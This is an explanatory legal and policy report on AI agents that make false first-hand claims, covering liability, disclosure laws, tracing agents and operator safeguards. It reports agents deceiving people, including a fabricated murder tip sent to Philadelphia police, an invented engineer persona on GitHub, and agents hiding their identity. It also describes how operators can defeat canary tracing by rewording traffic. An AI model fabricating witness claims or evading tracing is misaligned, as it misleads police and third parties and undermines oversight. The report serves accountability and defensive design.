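Defamation becomes possible if the submission identifies a real person. A name or an address might be enough to do that, but "a man in his thirties with a grey hatchback" normally isn't. US law generally requires a private individual to prove at least negligence. A public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, so much of the earlier difficulty with proving knowledge applies here too.

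*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) suggests how courts may treat false statements by a model. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that the output might be wrong and hadn't believed the claim. A detective reading a tip form filled in by an agent posing as a witness gets no such warning, so the agent's operator would find this defence much harder to use.

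Many states also give legal protection to reports to police, so that honest people aren't afraid to make them. In 2021, California stopped protecting a false accusation of a crime if the person making it knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. An operator who ignored repeated warnings about invented tips could therefore lose the protection without knowing about the particular tip.

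### California's AB 316

California has dealt more directly than any other state with the argument that the AI did it. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from asserting as a defence that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". AB 316, a bill by the assembly member Maggy Krell, added the section. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0 and enactment on 13 October 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

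The bill originally consisted of the ban and a definition of AI. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, two business groups, objected that courts might read it as barring any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to who had caused the harm. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September to clarify this, according to a floor analysis for the California Legislature. The final law lets defendants present evidence on causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and others' share of the fault.

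The law therefore changes fairly little. Suppose an agent sends an invented tip to police in Sacramento, and an innocent man loses his job after they question him. The operator can't escape responsibility by arguing that the model decided to send the tip by itself. It can still argue that nobody could have expected a shopping assistant to write to the police, or that the police ignored an obvious contradiction, and the man must still prove every element of his claim. The law also doesn't address crimes, so it wouldn't satisfy the knowledge requirement in a case like Philadelphia's.

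The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's prohibition "narrow but targeted" and says that some AI developers have tried the defence. In its analysis, the Senate committee described one attempt, by Air Canada, and found no example of the defence succeeding. The Children's Advocacy Institute (2025), which sponsored the bill, told the governor that the bill clarified "what even the opposition agrees should be the law". If that is right, AB 316 mostly saves claimants the expense of fighting a defence that would fail anyway.

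The remaining defence, that the operator could not have foreseen the false statement, will probably weaken with time. Before October 2026, an operator could say with some justification that it was hard to imagine an agent inventing a murder witness. This claim is less believable now that the case has been in the national news.

No US court seems to have ruled yet on an AI agent's false claim of first-hand knowledge, under AB 316 or any other law. The federal response in 2026 has focused on reporting. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House now requires disclosure, which helps people learn about an incident but doesn't give them a claim for compensation.

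### Reviews by customers who don't exist

US law is most specific about false claims of first-hand knowledge when they are used to sell things. A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule, in force since October 2024, bars businesses from writing, creating or selling a consumer review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they have used the product, or what they experienced. An agent that posts a review as a satisfied hotel guest would break the rule on all three counts.

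Under the rule, a business that buys reviews, or spreads false testimonials about itself, is liable if it knew or should have known that they were false. The clause on writing or creating false reviews and testimonials does not include that condition. But to collect civil penalties, the FTC must show that the business knew its conduct was deceptive and against the rule, or that the circumstances fairly imply that it knew. The maximum penalty in 2025 was $53,088 per violation, so a hotel that invented 200 guests could in theory owe about $10.6 million.

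The phrase "should have known" is the important one for AI agents. If a hotel tells a marketing firm's agent to "improve our ratings" and 200 enthusiastic reviews appear overnight, the hotel can't defend itself just by saying that it never asked for reviews from invented guests. Pennsylvania's false-report law has no equivalent standard.

Enforcement has been light so far. In December 2025 the FTC sent ten companies warning letters about possible violations, but the letters are not findings that the companies broke the rule. The same month, it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused in 2024 of offering a tool that could generate detailed reviews with facts its users never supplied. That case relied on the FTC's general powers over deceptive practices, not the new rule, but dropping it suggests that the agency now prefers to pursue those who post fake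 reviews rather than those who make the writing tools.

The rule covers little outside commerce. A post counts as a consumer review only if it appears on a site that exists at least partly to collect and display reviews, and as a testimonial only if it is promotional. Meta AI's claim in a private parents' group to have a child in a New York school programme doesn't fit either definition well. The Zurich researchers' invented abuse survivors don't fit at all, since they weren't reviewing anything.

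### Fraud under UK law

The Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to dishonestly make a false representation, intending to make a gain or cause someone a loss. The maximum sentence is ten years. The offence is complete once the person makes the representation, even if nobody believes it or loses anything.

The 2006 Act also covers statements that only a machine reads. A person can make a representation by submitting it to any system designed to receive, convey or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". A false insurance claim can therefore still be fraud if it goes straight to a spam folder. Older deception offences generally required a human victim whose mind the lie could affect, which caused trouble when computers began approving payments.

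This provision concerns statements made to machines. When a machine writes the statement, the prosecution must still show what a human knew, but the standard is lower than Pennsylvania's. A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it is "or might be" so. Suppose a company uses an agent to claim compensation for delayed train passengers and knows that the agent sometimes invents delays. If the company sends 1,000 claims without checking them and keeps a share of the money, it could be guilty over the invented claims even if it didn't know which ones they were. The prosecution would also have to prove dishonesty, but it might not be hard to persuade a jury of that.

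A false murder tip usually isn't fraud, because the Fraud Act covers only gains and losses of money or other property. A closer match in England and Wales is wasting police time, an offence under the Criminal Law Act 1967. A person commits it by knowingly making a false report that suggests they have information relevant to a police inquiry, and so causing police to waste work. This offence is even harder to apply to the Philadelphia case than section 4906, because it requires wasted work as well as knowledge.

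### An anonymous tip is not testimony

Federal Rule of Evidence 602 lets a witness testify about something only if there is enough evidence to support a finding that the witness has personal knowledge of it. The witness's own testimony can be enough, so someone who says "I was at the window" normally passes. The judge can admit the testimony without believing it, and the jury decides whether to believe it after the other side has questioned the witness under oath.

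An AI agent can't testify as a witness with first-hand knowledge. In the Philadelphia case, no human could have testified in its place, because none saw what the tip describes. When an agent relays what a real user saw, the user can testify, so the agent's message hardly matters. An Anthropic engineer could explain how the test worked and introduce the transcript, but that would be evidence about the agent, not the murder.

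Agents that did observe what they report raise a different problem. If an agent ran a program's tests and reported two failures, a court would treat the report more like an instrument's output than like testimony, and would ask whether the process produces accurate results. The hearsay rule, which excludes many statements made outside court, covers assertions by a "person", so it may not apply to the report. In August 2025 the federal courts' rule-makers published for comment a proposed Rule 707, which would require some machine-generated evidence to pass the reliability test that applies to experts. An engineer can usually check a reported test failure more simply by running the test again.

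Police can act on far less evidence than a court needs. They can reread a file or review footage they already hold without any particular level of suspicion. They need reasonable suspicion to stop somebody, and an anonymous tip sometimes provides it. In *Navarette v. California* (2014), a 911 caller said a pickup truck had just run her off the road. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that officers could stop the truck. It relied partly on the caller's claim to have witnessed the driving, and partly on the 911 system's ability to trace callers, which discourages lies.

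A claim of first-hand knowledge has legal force before anyone has tested it. An agent that writes "he just ran me off the road" makes the kind of claim that the Court gave weight to in *Navarette*. The Court trusted that claim partly because the call could be traced, and a tip sent through a web form may be much harder to trace. If the case reached trial, a judge might admit the tip to explain why officers looked for the truck, but generally not to prove how the driver behaved.

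### Tracing an agent to its owner

All these routes need a defendant. The Philadelphia police had one only because Anthropic came forward, and the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun could have stayed silent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators can usually trace one incident with ordinary methods, such as platform records and payment trails, but that these methods are too slow for thousands of incidents.

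The recipient has the message but doesn't know which company's model wrote it. The vendor, the company that hosts the model, has logs linked to customer accounts but doesn't know which of its many sessions contacted the recipient. Chocron and colleagues propose linking the message to the logs with a canary, a signal that investigators put into something the agent will read.

In the simplest version, an investigator replies to the agent with an unusual reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19. The agent passes the reply to its language model, so the code ends up in the model vendor's log. The investigator then gives vendors the code and the approximate time of the reply, and each vendor searches its sessions from around then for the code. Only authorised bodies could request a search, and they wouldn't see anybody else's conversations.

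In tests without filtering, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they put into a conversation or a server's response. Ordinary software sometimes strips text from web pages before the model sees it, so it matters where on the page a code is placed. In the results they show, codes in the visible text got through more than 60 per cent of the time, even when another language model had condensed the page first.

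A malicious operator can defeat these codes by rewording everything before it reaches the vendor. The investigator then uses traits of meaning or style, such as an angry caller or a particular way of organising a page. A single trait isn't enough to identify anyone, so the investigator secretly picks several from a longer list, and the vendor reports sessions that contain enough of them. The table gives the results with five secret traits. In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the whole list, but not which five traits the investigator picked, and tries to replace every trait on it.

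| Setting | Traits required | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting works very well in conversations, where each trait appears in only a few places. But in a separate test with nine traits, it also removed 28 per cent of the names and 27 per cent of the numbers from the messages. Losing such details would seriously hinder a swindler who needed to remember a victim's bank. Operators could instead discard every suspicious message, but at one strict setting they would also have discarded 84 per cent of ordinary conversations.

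The false matches are a bigger problem for liability. If 10,000 conversations are active in the time window, a rate of 1.5 per cent produces about 150 innocent matches alongside the right one. Requiring six of nine traits lowers the rate to 0.2 per cent, or about 20 matches, but the search then finds only 79 per cent of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues present the output as a list of candidates for review, and treating a match as proof would be wrong. The conversations were also synthetic, and the figure for hacking exercises comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, so error rates on real traffic could be quite different.

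The method works only if the agent reads something the investigator has already planted. The Philadelphia agent sent one message, left no contact details and had no reason to return. A police website could show each visitor a different reference code and store it with the tip. If an agent read the page, the code would probably appear in its vendor's log. A human witness, though, might worry that the code was there to track them. Vendors could also search their logs for the wording of the tip, as long as the operator hadn't changed it before sending.

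If the operator runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no vendor to ask for records. If the operator switches between several companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's did, each company has only part of the record. Identifying the operator also depends on vendors keeping their logs long enough, and an account may belong to someone whose password the operator stole.

When the search finds the right session, the log can help prove knowledge as well as supply the name. It contains the instructions that the operator's software sent to the model, and an instruction such as "say that you saw his van" is about the best evidence of knowledge a prosecutor could get.

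## Deciding whether the poster had to say it was an AI

A duty to disclose that a poster is an AI is separate from any ban on false statements. An agent that writes "I'm an AI agent, and I saw a man run from the house" has met the duty, even if it saw nobody. Meta AI likewise made a false claim without hiding that it was an AI when it told the New York parents' group that it had a child. If an agent posts under a human name, it breaks the duty even when what it posts is true, such as a correct report that two tests fail. The US rule on fake reviews applies to false content instead, so it bans a review from an invented hotel guest whether a person or a machine made the guest up.

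Disclosure still helps recipients because it narrows down what the sender could know. A detective who learns that an AI wrote "I recall seeing someone" will immediately ask whose memory it is. It may belong to a real neighbour whose account the agent is relaying.

Three invented examples show what the main rules cover. One agent sends a tip about a murder through a police web form. Another comments on a public health forum, posing as a nurse, and isn't selling anything. A third approves a change to an open-source program under the name of an engineer who doesn't exist. A company runs each agent, and nobody reads the messages before they go out.

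### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has the broadest of these rules. Under Article 50(1) of its AI Act, the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. That includes a company that builds an agent for its own use.

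The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to agents. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, both to the person instructing it and to anyone else it deals with. If the provider can't predict whom the agent will deal with, the provider must design and instruct it to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. A person acting for an organisation, such as a detective, also counts.

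The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In discussing the May draft, Conventus Law pointed out that the Act never uses the word "agent". A provider could therefore argue that the Commission has interpreted the Act too broadly.

The duty fairly clearly applies to the forum comment and the code review, because the Commission lists bots on social networks and coding agents among the systems covered. The police tip is less certain. The duty applies to systems capable of a two-way exchange, and submitting a form that allows no reply is barely an exchange. But the Commission accepts that an AI can start the interaction and that a single message and reply can be enough. An agent that asks the police to get in touch is inviting a reply, so the duty probably applies.

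Under one of two exceptions, a provider needn't arrange disclosure if it is obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission wants this exception kept to cases where there is "almost no doubt left", and gives the example of a code review chatbot available only to professional developers. Developers expect a machine when they open a review tool. Lena Brandt would not have qualified, because a developer who reads a comment apparently from an engineer in Germany expects a person to have written it.

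The other exception covers AI systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. It lets police run an undercover AI, but it doesn't excuse an agent just because it is writing to the police. It also doesn't cover systems that the public uses to report crimes, so a police chatbot that takes a witness's statement must tell the witness that it is an AI.

Article 50(4) also requires deployers, meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority, to label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as health or law enforcement. They don't have to label the text if a competent person has properly reviewed it, beyond checking its spelling, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A private individual who has a chatbot write forum posts for purely personal reasons doesn't have to label them.

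These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that July, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left this date in place. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only grace period within Article 50 was for machine-readable marks on the output of older systems, and it ended on 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

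Claude sent the tip to Philadelphia, which is outside the EU, 15 days before the duties began. A similar test today could raise the question of whether the AI had to disclose what it was, because the Act also binds foreign providers when people in the EU receive the output. The Commission allows for unforeseeable cases, but an operator that picks pages at random from the whole web could hardly claim that reaching a German police form was unforeseeable. The Act also excludes testing before a system's release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

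### California's bot law and newer state laws

California has had a bot law since July 2019. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a commercial sale or "to influence a vote in an election". Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the section.

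The law is narrow even for salespeople. A company that hides its bot but describes its product accurately might not break it, since it isn't deceiving anyone about the content. The law also covers only bots. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) quotes its definition of a bot as an automated online account whose posts are all, or almost all, not the work of a person. An agent that fills in a police form has no account there, so the law probably doesn't cover it. The Assembly passed AB 410, a bill to amend the law, but LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) shows that a Senate committee held it back in August 2025.

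The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) forbid using a chatbot in trade with a consumer in a way that could make a reasonable consumer believe it is human, unless the consumer gets a clear notice. Maine's 2025 law doesn't require proof of intent, and according to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), a claimant needn't show that anyone was misled. Utah requires ordinary sellers to disclose the AI only when a consumer clearly asks.

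Washington's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to companion chatbots, meaning those that can sustain a relationship with a user. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is an AI at the start and every three hours. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Chatbot Laws* that Washington and Connecticut also require reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human. This requirement is closer to a ban on a false statement than to a labelling rule, but it covers only the claim to be human. A companion chatbot could admit to being an AI and then falsely claim to have worked for years as a nurse without violating it.

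The rules lead to these answers about whether the agent in each of the three examples had to say it was an AI.

| Rule | Police tip | Comment as a nurse | Code review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Article 50(1), direct interaction | Probably, though a one-way form is arguable | Yes | Yes |
| EU, Article 50(4), published text | No, since it is private correspondence | Yes, if it informs the public about health | Normally no |
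| California's bot law | No | No, since it concerns no sale or election | No |
| Maine's chatbot law | No | No | No, unless it is part of trade with a consumer |
| Washington's companion chatbot law, from 2027 | No | No | No |

Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026) reports that a new California law will make large businesses disclose their chatbots from 2027. However, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft US Senate bill that would override state AI laws.

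### Strangers get less protection than users

The American rows of the table are almost entirely "no" because state legislators were thinking of customers and chatbot users. All 12 state chatbot laws that Eichen and Leong compared, one of which was still awaiting a governor's signature, require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI. A detective, a forum member or a software maintainer is not the agent's user. They never opened a chatbot, so they have less reason than a user to suspect that the poster is an AI.

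One argument for leaving strangers out of a disclosure law is that a duty to label every AI-assisted message would apply to a real witness who needs help with a form as well as to an agent that invents a witness. Such a duty might also be unconstitutional in the United States. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, and a state that required labels on unpaid political comments would have to explain why its rule was different. Courts have not settled whether that protection extends to a post that no human wrote or read. A law that covered only agents that contact people without a human approving the message would mostly avoid burdening real witnesses who use AI for help.

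The EU's guidelines protect strangers, but Article 50(1) binds only the provider. Suppose a provider sells an agent that identifies itself as an AI by default, and a customer instructs it to pose as a nurse. As a deployer, the customer has no duty under that paragraph, so the regulator would have to ask whether the provider had made the disclosure too easy to switch off. If the agent's comment also falls outside Article 50(4), perhaps because it is only about what to wear on a ward, nobody may have broken the disclosure rules.

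### GitHub, Reddit and Wikipedia

Websites can set stricter rules than legislators, and their rules apply to whoever posts. Under GitHub's terms, only a human can create an account. A person may set up a machine account for automated tasks, but must accept the terms and take responsibility for what it does. An agent that registers its own accounts, as the Mythos 5 agent did when it invented Lena Brandt, breaks these terms regardless of what it posts.

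GitHub's terms mainly cover who is responsible, and a machine account can look just like a person's. Individual projects largely decide whether to require disclosure. Fedora, which makes a version of the Linux operating system, has asked contributors since 2025 to disclose when an AI tool produced a significant part of their work. LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, requires a human to review AI-written contributions before submitting them and bars agents that act in its discussions without human approval.

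Reddit forbids deceptive impersonation across the site. In March 2026 it announced that it would label automated accounts and ask accounts that behaved suspiciously to show that a human ran them. Individual forums can set stricter rules. The forum in the Zurich experiment already banned undisclosed AI, so the researchers broke its rules even though a law like California's wouldn't have covered most of their comments.

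Wikipedia is the strictest of the three. Anyone who wants to run a bot on the English edition generally has to get approval first, use a separate account that is clearly a bot's, and take responsibility for the bot's edits. In March 2026 its editors also banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, with narrow exceptions for copy-editing and translation.

404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that an agent called Tom submitted and added to Wikipedia articles, then published several angry blog posts after editors caught and banned it. Tom listed Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight among the articles it had written. It wrote that its edits "cited verifiable sources" and that it had then been "interrogated about whether I was real enough" to have chosen the subjects.

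Tom's point about sources has some merit, because Wikipedia doesn't accept an editor's own experience as evidence. A claim in an article is supposed to rest on a published source that anyone can read, so it shouldn't matter much who typed it. But volunteers have to check that the source supports the claim, and an agent can produce articles faster than they can check them. They also need to reach a person who can stop the agent if it keeps making the same mistake. Those are good reasons to require approval even for a bot whose edits are all accurate.

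The blog posts show that a ban can do little once the agent can publish elsewhere. A website can block an account or remove its posts, but it can't fine the operator. Police websites could at least set their own rule, with a tip form that asks whether an AI is filling it in and, if so, whether a person saw what the tip describes. An agent relaying a neighbour's account could answer both questions truthfully.

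### Police who use AI personas

Some deception by AI may be justified, and undercover police work is the strongest example. Officers have long lied about who they are to catch people who would never talk to the police. In *Lewis v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had sold drugs at his home to a federal agent who used a false name. If an officer may spend months posing as a child to identify someone who abuses children, an AI could do the same work without exposing the officer to the conversations. It would also leave a complete transcript for a judge to examine, which human undercover work often doesn't. The method would be useless if the AI had to disclose that it was an AI.

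American police have already bought AI agents that pose as people. In April 2025, 404 Media's *This 'College Protester' Isn't Real. It's an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* described Overwatch, which the New York company Massive Blue markets as "lifelike virtual agents" that infiltrate criminal networks through social media and text messages. Police departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it. Its intended targets included suspected drug and human traffickers, as well as "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists.

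The main objection is that the targets include protesters. The case for lying to a suspected trafficker depends on the suspicion of a crime, and protesting isn't a crime. Human undercover work is expensive, so police have to choose whom to deceive. A department with a thousand AI personas could befriend everyone who posts about a demonstration. Protesters who learn of this will also have reason to distrust real newcomers.

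An AI persona might also talk someone into a crime. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction because government agents had spent more than two years writing to a man under false identities before he ordered illegal material. An AI persona doesn't tire, so it could keep that up with hundreds of people. Its invented details could also mislead investigators. If a persona claims to have watched a drug delivery, another police force that collects the post will have a false witness account on file.

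Police departments were paying for Overwatch with very little public evidence that it worked. 404 Media found that it had not led to any known arrests as of the summer before the article, which would be 2024. It may still have helped, since investigations take time and police can use intelligence without arresting anybody. But to justify the deception, a department should be able to report how many people its personas contacted, how many of them were already suspects, and how many conversations gave investigators something they could confirm elsewhere.

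The Commission's conditions for the EU exception would help with some of this. The law that authorises the system must specify the purposes and circumstances of its use and protect the rights of third parties. A persona sent to chat with students on the off chance of finding a crime would be hard to justify under those conditions.

### Research on people who don't know

Researchers sometimes need deception for a similar reason, because people behave differently when they know what a study is about. For a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names got about 50 per cent more callbacks than equivalent ones with Black-sounding names. Every résumé claimed first-hand experience from jobs that nobody had held. If employers had been told this, they would hardly have discriminated,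 and the study would not have detected the bias.

An AI agent could run such a study today on a much larger scale. There is a good case for allowing it when the question matters, no honest method can answer it, and each person deceived loses little. An employer who reads a false résumé loses a few minutes, but someone who confides in an invented survivor of abuse, like those in the Zurich experiment, loses more. Scale also matters, because five minutes each for 5,000 employers is about 417 hours, while for five million it is more than 400,000.

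Researchers can often compromise by disclosing the AI later. Yan and colleagues' participants had agreed to take part in research and learned only afterwards that teammates could be AI. The EU's AI Act allows this because it excludes systems developed and used only for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell that they are speaking to an AI. The exclusion removes the duty to disclose, but researchers must still satisfy research ethics and data protection law.

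### What an agent loses by giving its name

Operators with honest aims also have a reason to hide their agents. Every program that requests a web page sends its name in a short text called a User-Agent. For example, a browser sends the name Chrome or Firefox, and OpenAI's software for fetching pages on a user's behalf sends ChatGPT-User. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray tested what happens when only that name changes (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026).

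They narrowed the 10,000 most popular web domains to 4,705 distinct sites that they could compare properly. Their program requested the same pages under 15 different names, using the same network address and software. In between, it requested each page three times as Chrome. A site counted as refusing a name only if it had served the page to Chrome all three times.

| Name the program gave | Sites that refused it |
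| --- | --- |
| Firefox, an ordinary browser | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User, which fetches pages for Anthropic's users | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| python-requests, a common programming tool | 23.1% |
| GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI | 26.2% |

About one popular site in five refuses a program that identifies itself as ChatGPT-User but serves the same program when it claims to be a browser. Some sites also turn away anything that isn't a full browser, whatever it calls itself. When Chen and colleagues counted those refusals too, claiming to be Chrome still eliminated 61 per cent of all refusals on a university network and 69 per cent on a home connection.

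The refusals rarely follow a published policy. Sites can list unwelcome programs in a file called robots.txt, but in 88 per cent of the cases where a site refused an agent that fetches pages for users, the site's file didn't exclude that agent. Cloudflare and Akamai, two companies that deliver and protect other people's websites, served 49 per cent of the sites and accounted for 75 per cent of the refusals. Some site owners may not know that they are turning agents away.

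The researchers' program called itself ChatGPT-User but wasn't ChatGPT, so sites that refused it were refusing an impostor, which doesn't show that they simply punish honesty. Chen and colleagues checked this with Anthropic's real fetching software, which sends requests from network addresses that Anthropic publishes. It received 77 per cent of 180 pages that sites had refused to give their imitation. The software itself declined to fetch another 14 per cent, and sites blocked only 2 per cent.

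People who run an agent without a large company's addresses behind it therefore lose the most. How much they lose depends on the name they give. The unknown research bot did fairly well, while a script that truthfully gave the name of its programming tool did worse than ChatGPT-User. Refusals are also less common on less popular sites, 8 to 11 per cent of which refused the agents that fetch pages for users.

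Even so, operators have a clear incentive to stop identifying their agents. If an agent compares prices on 1,000 popular sites, its operator can regain access to about 200 of them by changing one line of text. Chen and colleagues cite a report that one AI company has already switched to a generic browser name. As more operators do this, blocking by name stops only the agents that still identify themselves, and site owners undercount the agents in their traffic.

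The study measured only page reading, so it doesn't show what happens to agents that post. Those agents probably face similar or greater pressure to hide that they are AIs, because a maintainer or moderator has to spend time on each post. MJ Rathbun was open about being an AI and had its code rejected, while Kai Gritun didn't say on GitHub that it was one and had changes accepted. Two agents that submitted different code are not enough to show a pattern, but an operator who reads about them may conclude that hiding it helps get code accepted.

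### Signed agent identity

Chen and colleagues recommend signed requests, which would let a small operator prove its agent's identity without owning a range of network addresses. The operator creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published one. Anyone can copy the name ChatGPT-User, but only someone with OpenAI's secret key can produce its signature. OpenAI has signed its ChatGPT agent's requests this way since 2025.

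The Commission's guidelines suggest a related method that uses the digital wallets the EU is introducing, in which people and businesses can store official proofs about themselves. A wallet could also hold proof of who an agent is, whom it acts for and what it may do. A maintainer could then check that a reviewer is the agent of the company it names.

A signature would deal with impostors, but a site may have other reasons for refusing agents. It may want payment, which sites requested in 3.9 per cent of the refusals of AI names in the study, or it may want human readers who look at its advertisements. Signing helps an operator only if sites let the agent in. Because Cloudflare and Akamai enforce so many of the refusals, they would have a lot of influence over whose signatures count.

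Recipients would also need to see the result. The signature belongs to the web request, so a detective reading a tip the next morning wouldn't know about it unless the website had stored it with the text. The detective could infer very little from a missing signature, because most human witnesses wouldn't have one and a dishonest operator wouldn't add one. With a valid signature, the detective would know which operator to contact about the transcript, but not whether the sighting was true. A valid signature in July would have meant that the Philadelphia police didn't have to depend on Anthropic to come forward.

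Signed identity also conflicts with anonymous tips. The Commission wants an agent to disclose the person it is acting for, but a witness to a gang killing may be using an agent because she is afraid to be named. If she reads the draft and sends it herself, the duty to disclose the AI probably doesn't apply, because a human reviewed and sent the message. If the agent sends it, a sensible form would accept a signature from the company that runs the agent and let the witness remain anonymous. The guidelines don't provide for this.

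## Preventing, catching and reporting false submissions by one's own agents

Signatures and labels help a recipient find the operator after a false submission arrives. The operator can do more before then, and the easiest measure is to check whether the agent needs to send anything. An agent that compares prices or summarises court rulings, for example, only needs to read.

The Philadelphia test was less clear-cut because the task was to do what a visitor might do, which includes filling in forms. But Claude could have filled in the form and stopped before submitting it, as Anthropic evidently expected in the visa case.

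### Test on a copy of the site

If a test has to include submitting the form, the agent can use a copy. The operator saves the page to its own computer and changes the form so that it writes submissions to a file instead of sending them to the police. The operator can then read everything the agent would have sent.

Testing an agent on a copy of a form also lets the operator estimate how often it invents tips. If the agent fills in 300 copied tip forms without inventing anything, its true rate of invention is probably below 1 per cent, since an agent with a 1 per cent rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. But an agent with a rate just under 1 per cent would still send nearly 100 false tips through 10,000 real forms.

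Copies of websites sometimes fail to load, which is reportedly how Anthropic's agents came to submit real visa forms. A run should end if its copy is missing, and the agent's computer should have no connection to the real site. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) similarly recommends that cybersecurity testers check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often look for another way to complete the task when a target is offline.

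Anthropic also advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a configuration mistake makes the claim false, the model has a reason to doubt that anything it sees is real. The instruction applies whether or not there is a connection.

### Rewriting the Philadelphia instruction

Most of the bans in Anthropic's instructions for the Philadelphia test covered accounts, data and money, and none covered what a reader might believe. The harm from a false tip depends on who reads it, and a list of actions doesn't capture that.

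Adding "do not submit forms" would have stopped this tip. But the next one could go through a chat window or an email link, and the rule would also keep the agent from using search boxes, which are forms too. Whoever writes a list of forbidden actions has to think of every dangerous one in advance.

A better instruction for the same test might read:

> Make up example tasks for this page, and carry out only those that consist of reading. If a task would end with sending someone a message, put the message in your report instead of sending it. Treat every page as real, and assume that a person will act on anything sent through it. Never tell a recipient that anyone saw, did or lived through something unless a real person has told you so and wants it passed on, or your own record of this task shows it. If you are not sure whether an action sends something, don't take it, and say so in your report.

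The first paragraph would have been enough in the Philadelphia case. Claude's three sentences would have stayed in Anthropic's files and actually been example content.

The second paragraph matters for agents that have to send things. Its words about the agent's own record allow an agent to truthfully report that two software tests failed, even though no person watched them fail. A simpler rule, to tell real recipients only what a real person has vouched for, would be easier to remember but would forbid that report.

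The last paragraph changes the default by requiring the agent to leave out whatever is unclear. A list of bans would let it do anything the author forgot to mention.

### A rule or a block

The operator can also use software between the agent and the web to block submissions. Browsers normally fetch pages with GET requests and send completed forms with POST requests. Refusing every POST request blocks submissions through most tip forms and still lets the agent read most pages.

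The block keeps the agent from searching sites that use POST for searches. It doesn't stop actions triggered by a GET request, such as canceling a subscription through a link in an email, or email, which doesn't go through the browser. An agent that can write and run programs could also bypass a block inside its browser, so the block has to be somewhere the agent can't change it.

| Submission | List of banned actions | General rule about vouching | Block on web submissions |
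| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Philadelphia tip | Allowed | Forbidden | Stopped |
| The same tip, sent by email | Allowed | Forbidden | Gets through |
| Lena Brandt's comment | The list bans opening the account but not the comment | Forbidden | Stopped, unless the agent has permission to post on GitHub |
| A neighbour's true account, relayed at her request | Allowed | Allowed | Stopped |
| A neighbour's lie, relayed at her request | Allowed | Allowed | Stopped |
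| 500 accurate messages that nobody wants | Allowed | Allowed | Stopped |

Forbidding an action is weaker than blocking it, because a rule works only if the model follows it. Mythos 5 often failed to follow a reminder of its limits given only a few turns earlier. A model that treats its recipients as fictional may also fail to apply a rule about real recipients, so the rewritten instruction is to treat every page as real.

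Most operators should probably use both. They can block submissions by default, allow them on a few named sites, and rely on the rule there.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the January 2026 document that describes how Claude should behave, comes close to containing such a rule, so an operator might hope that Claude's training makes a separate one unnecessary. Anthropic tells Claude to "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with", which includes recipients as well as users, and expects it not to deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for. An operator may give Claude a persona with a different name, but Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who asks "directly and sincerely".

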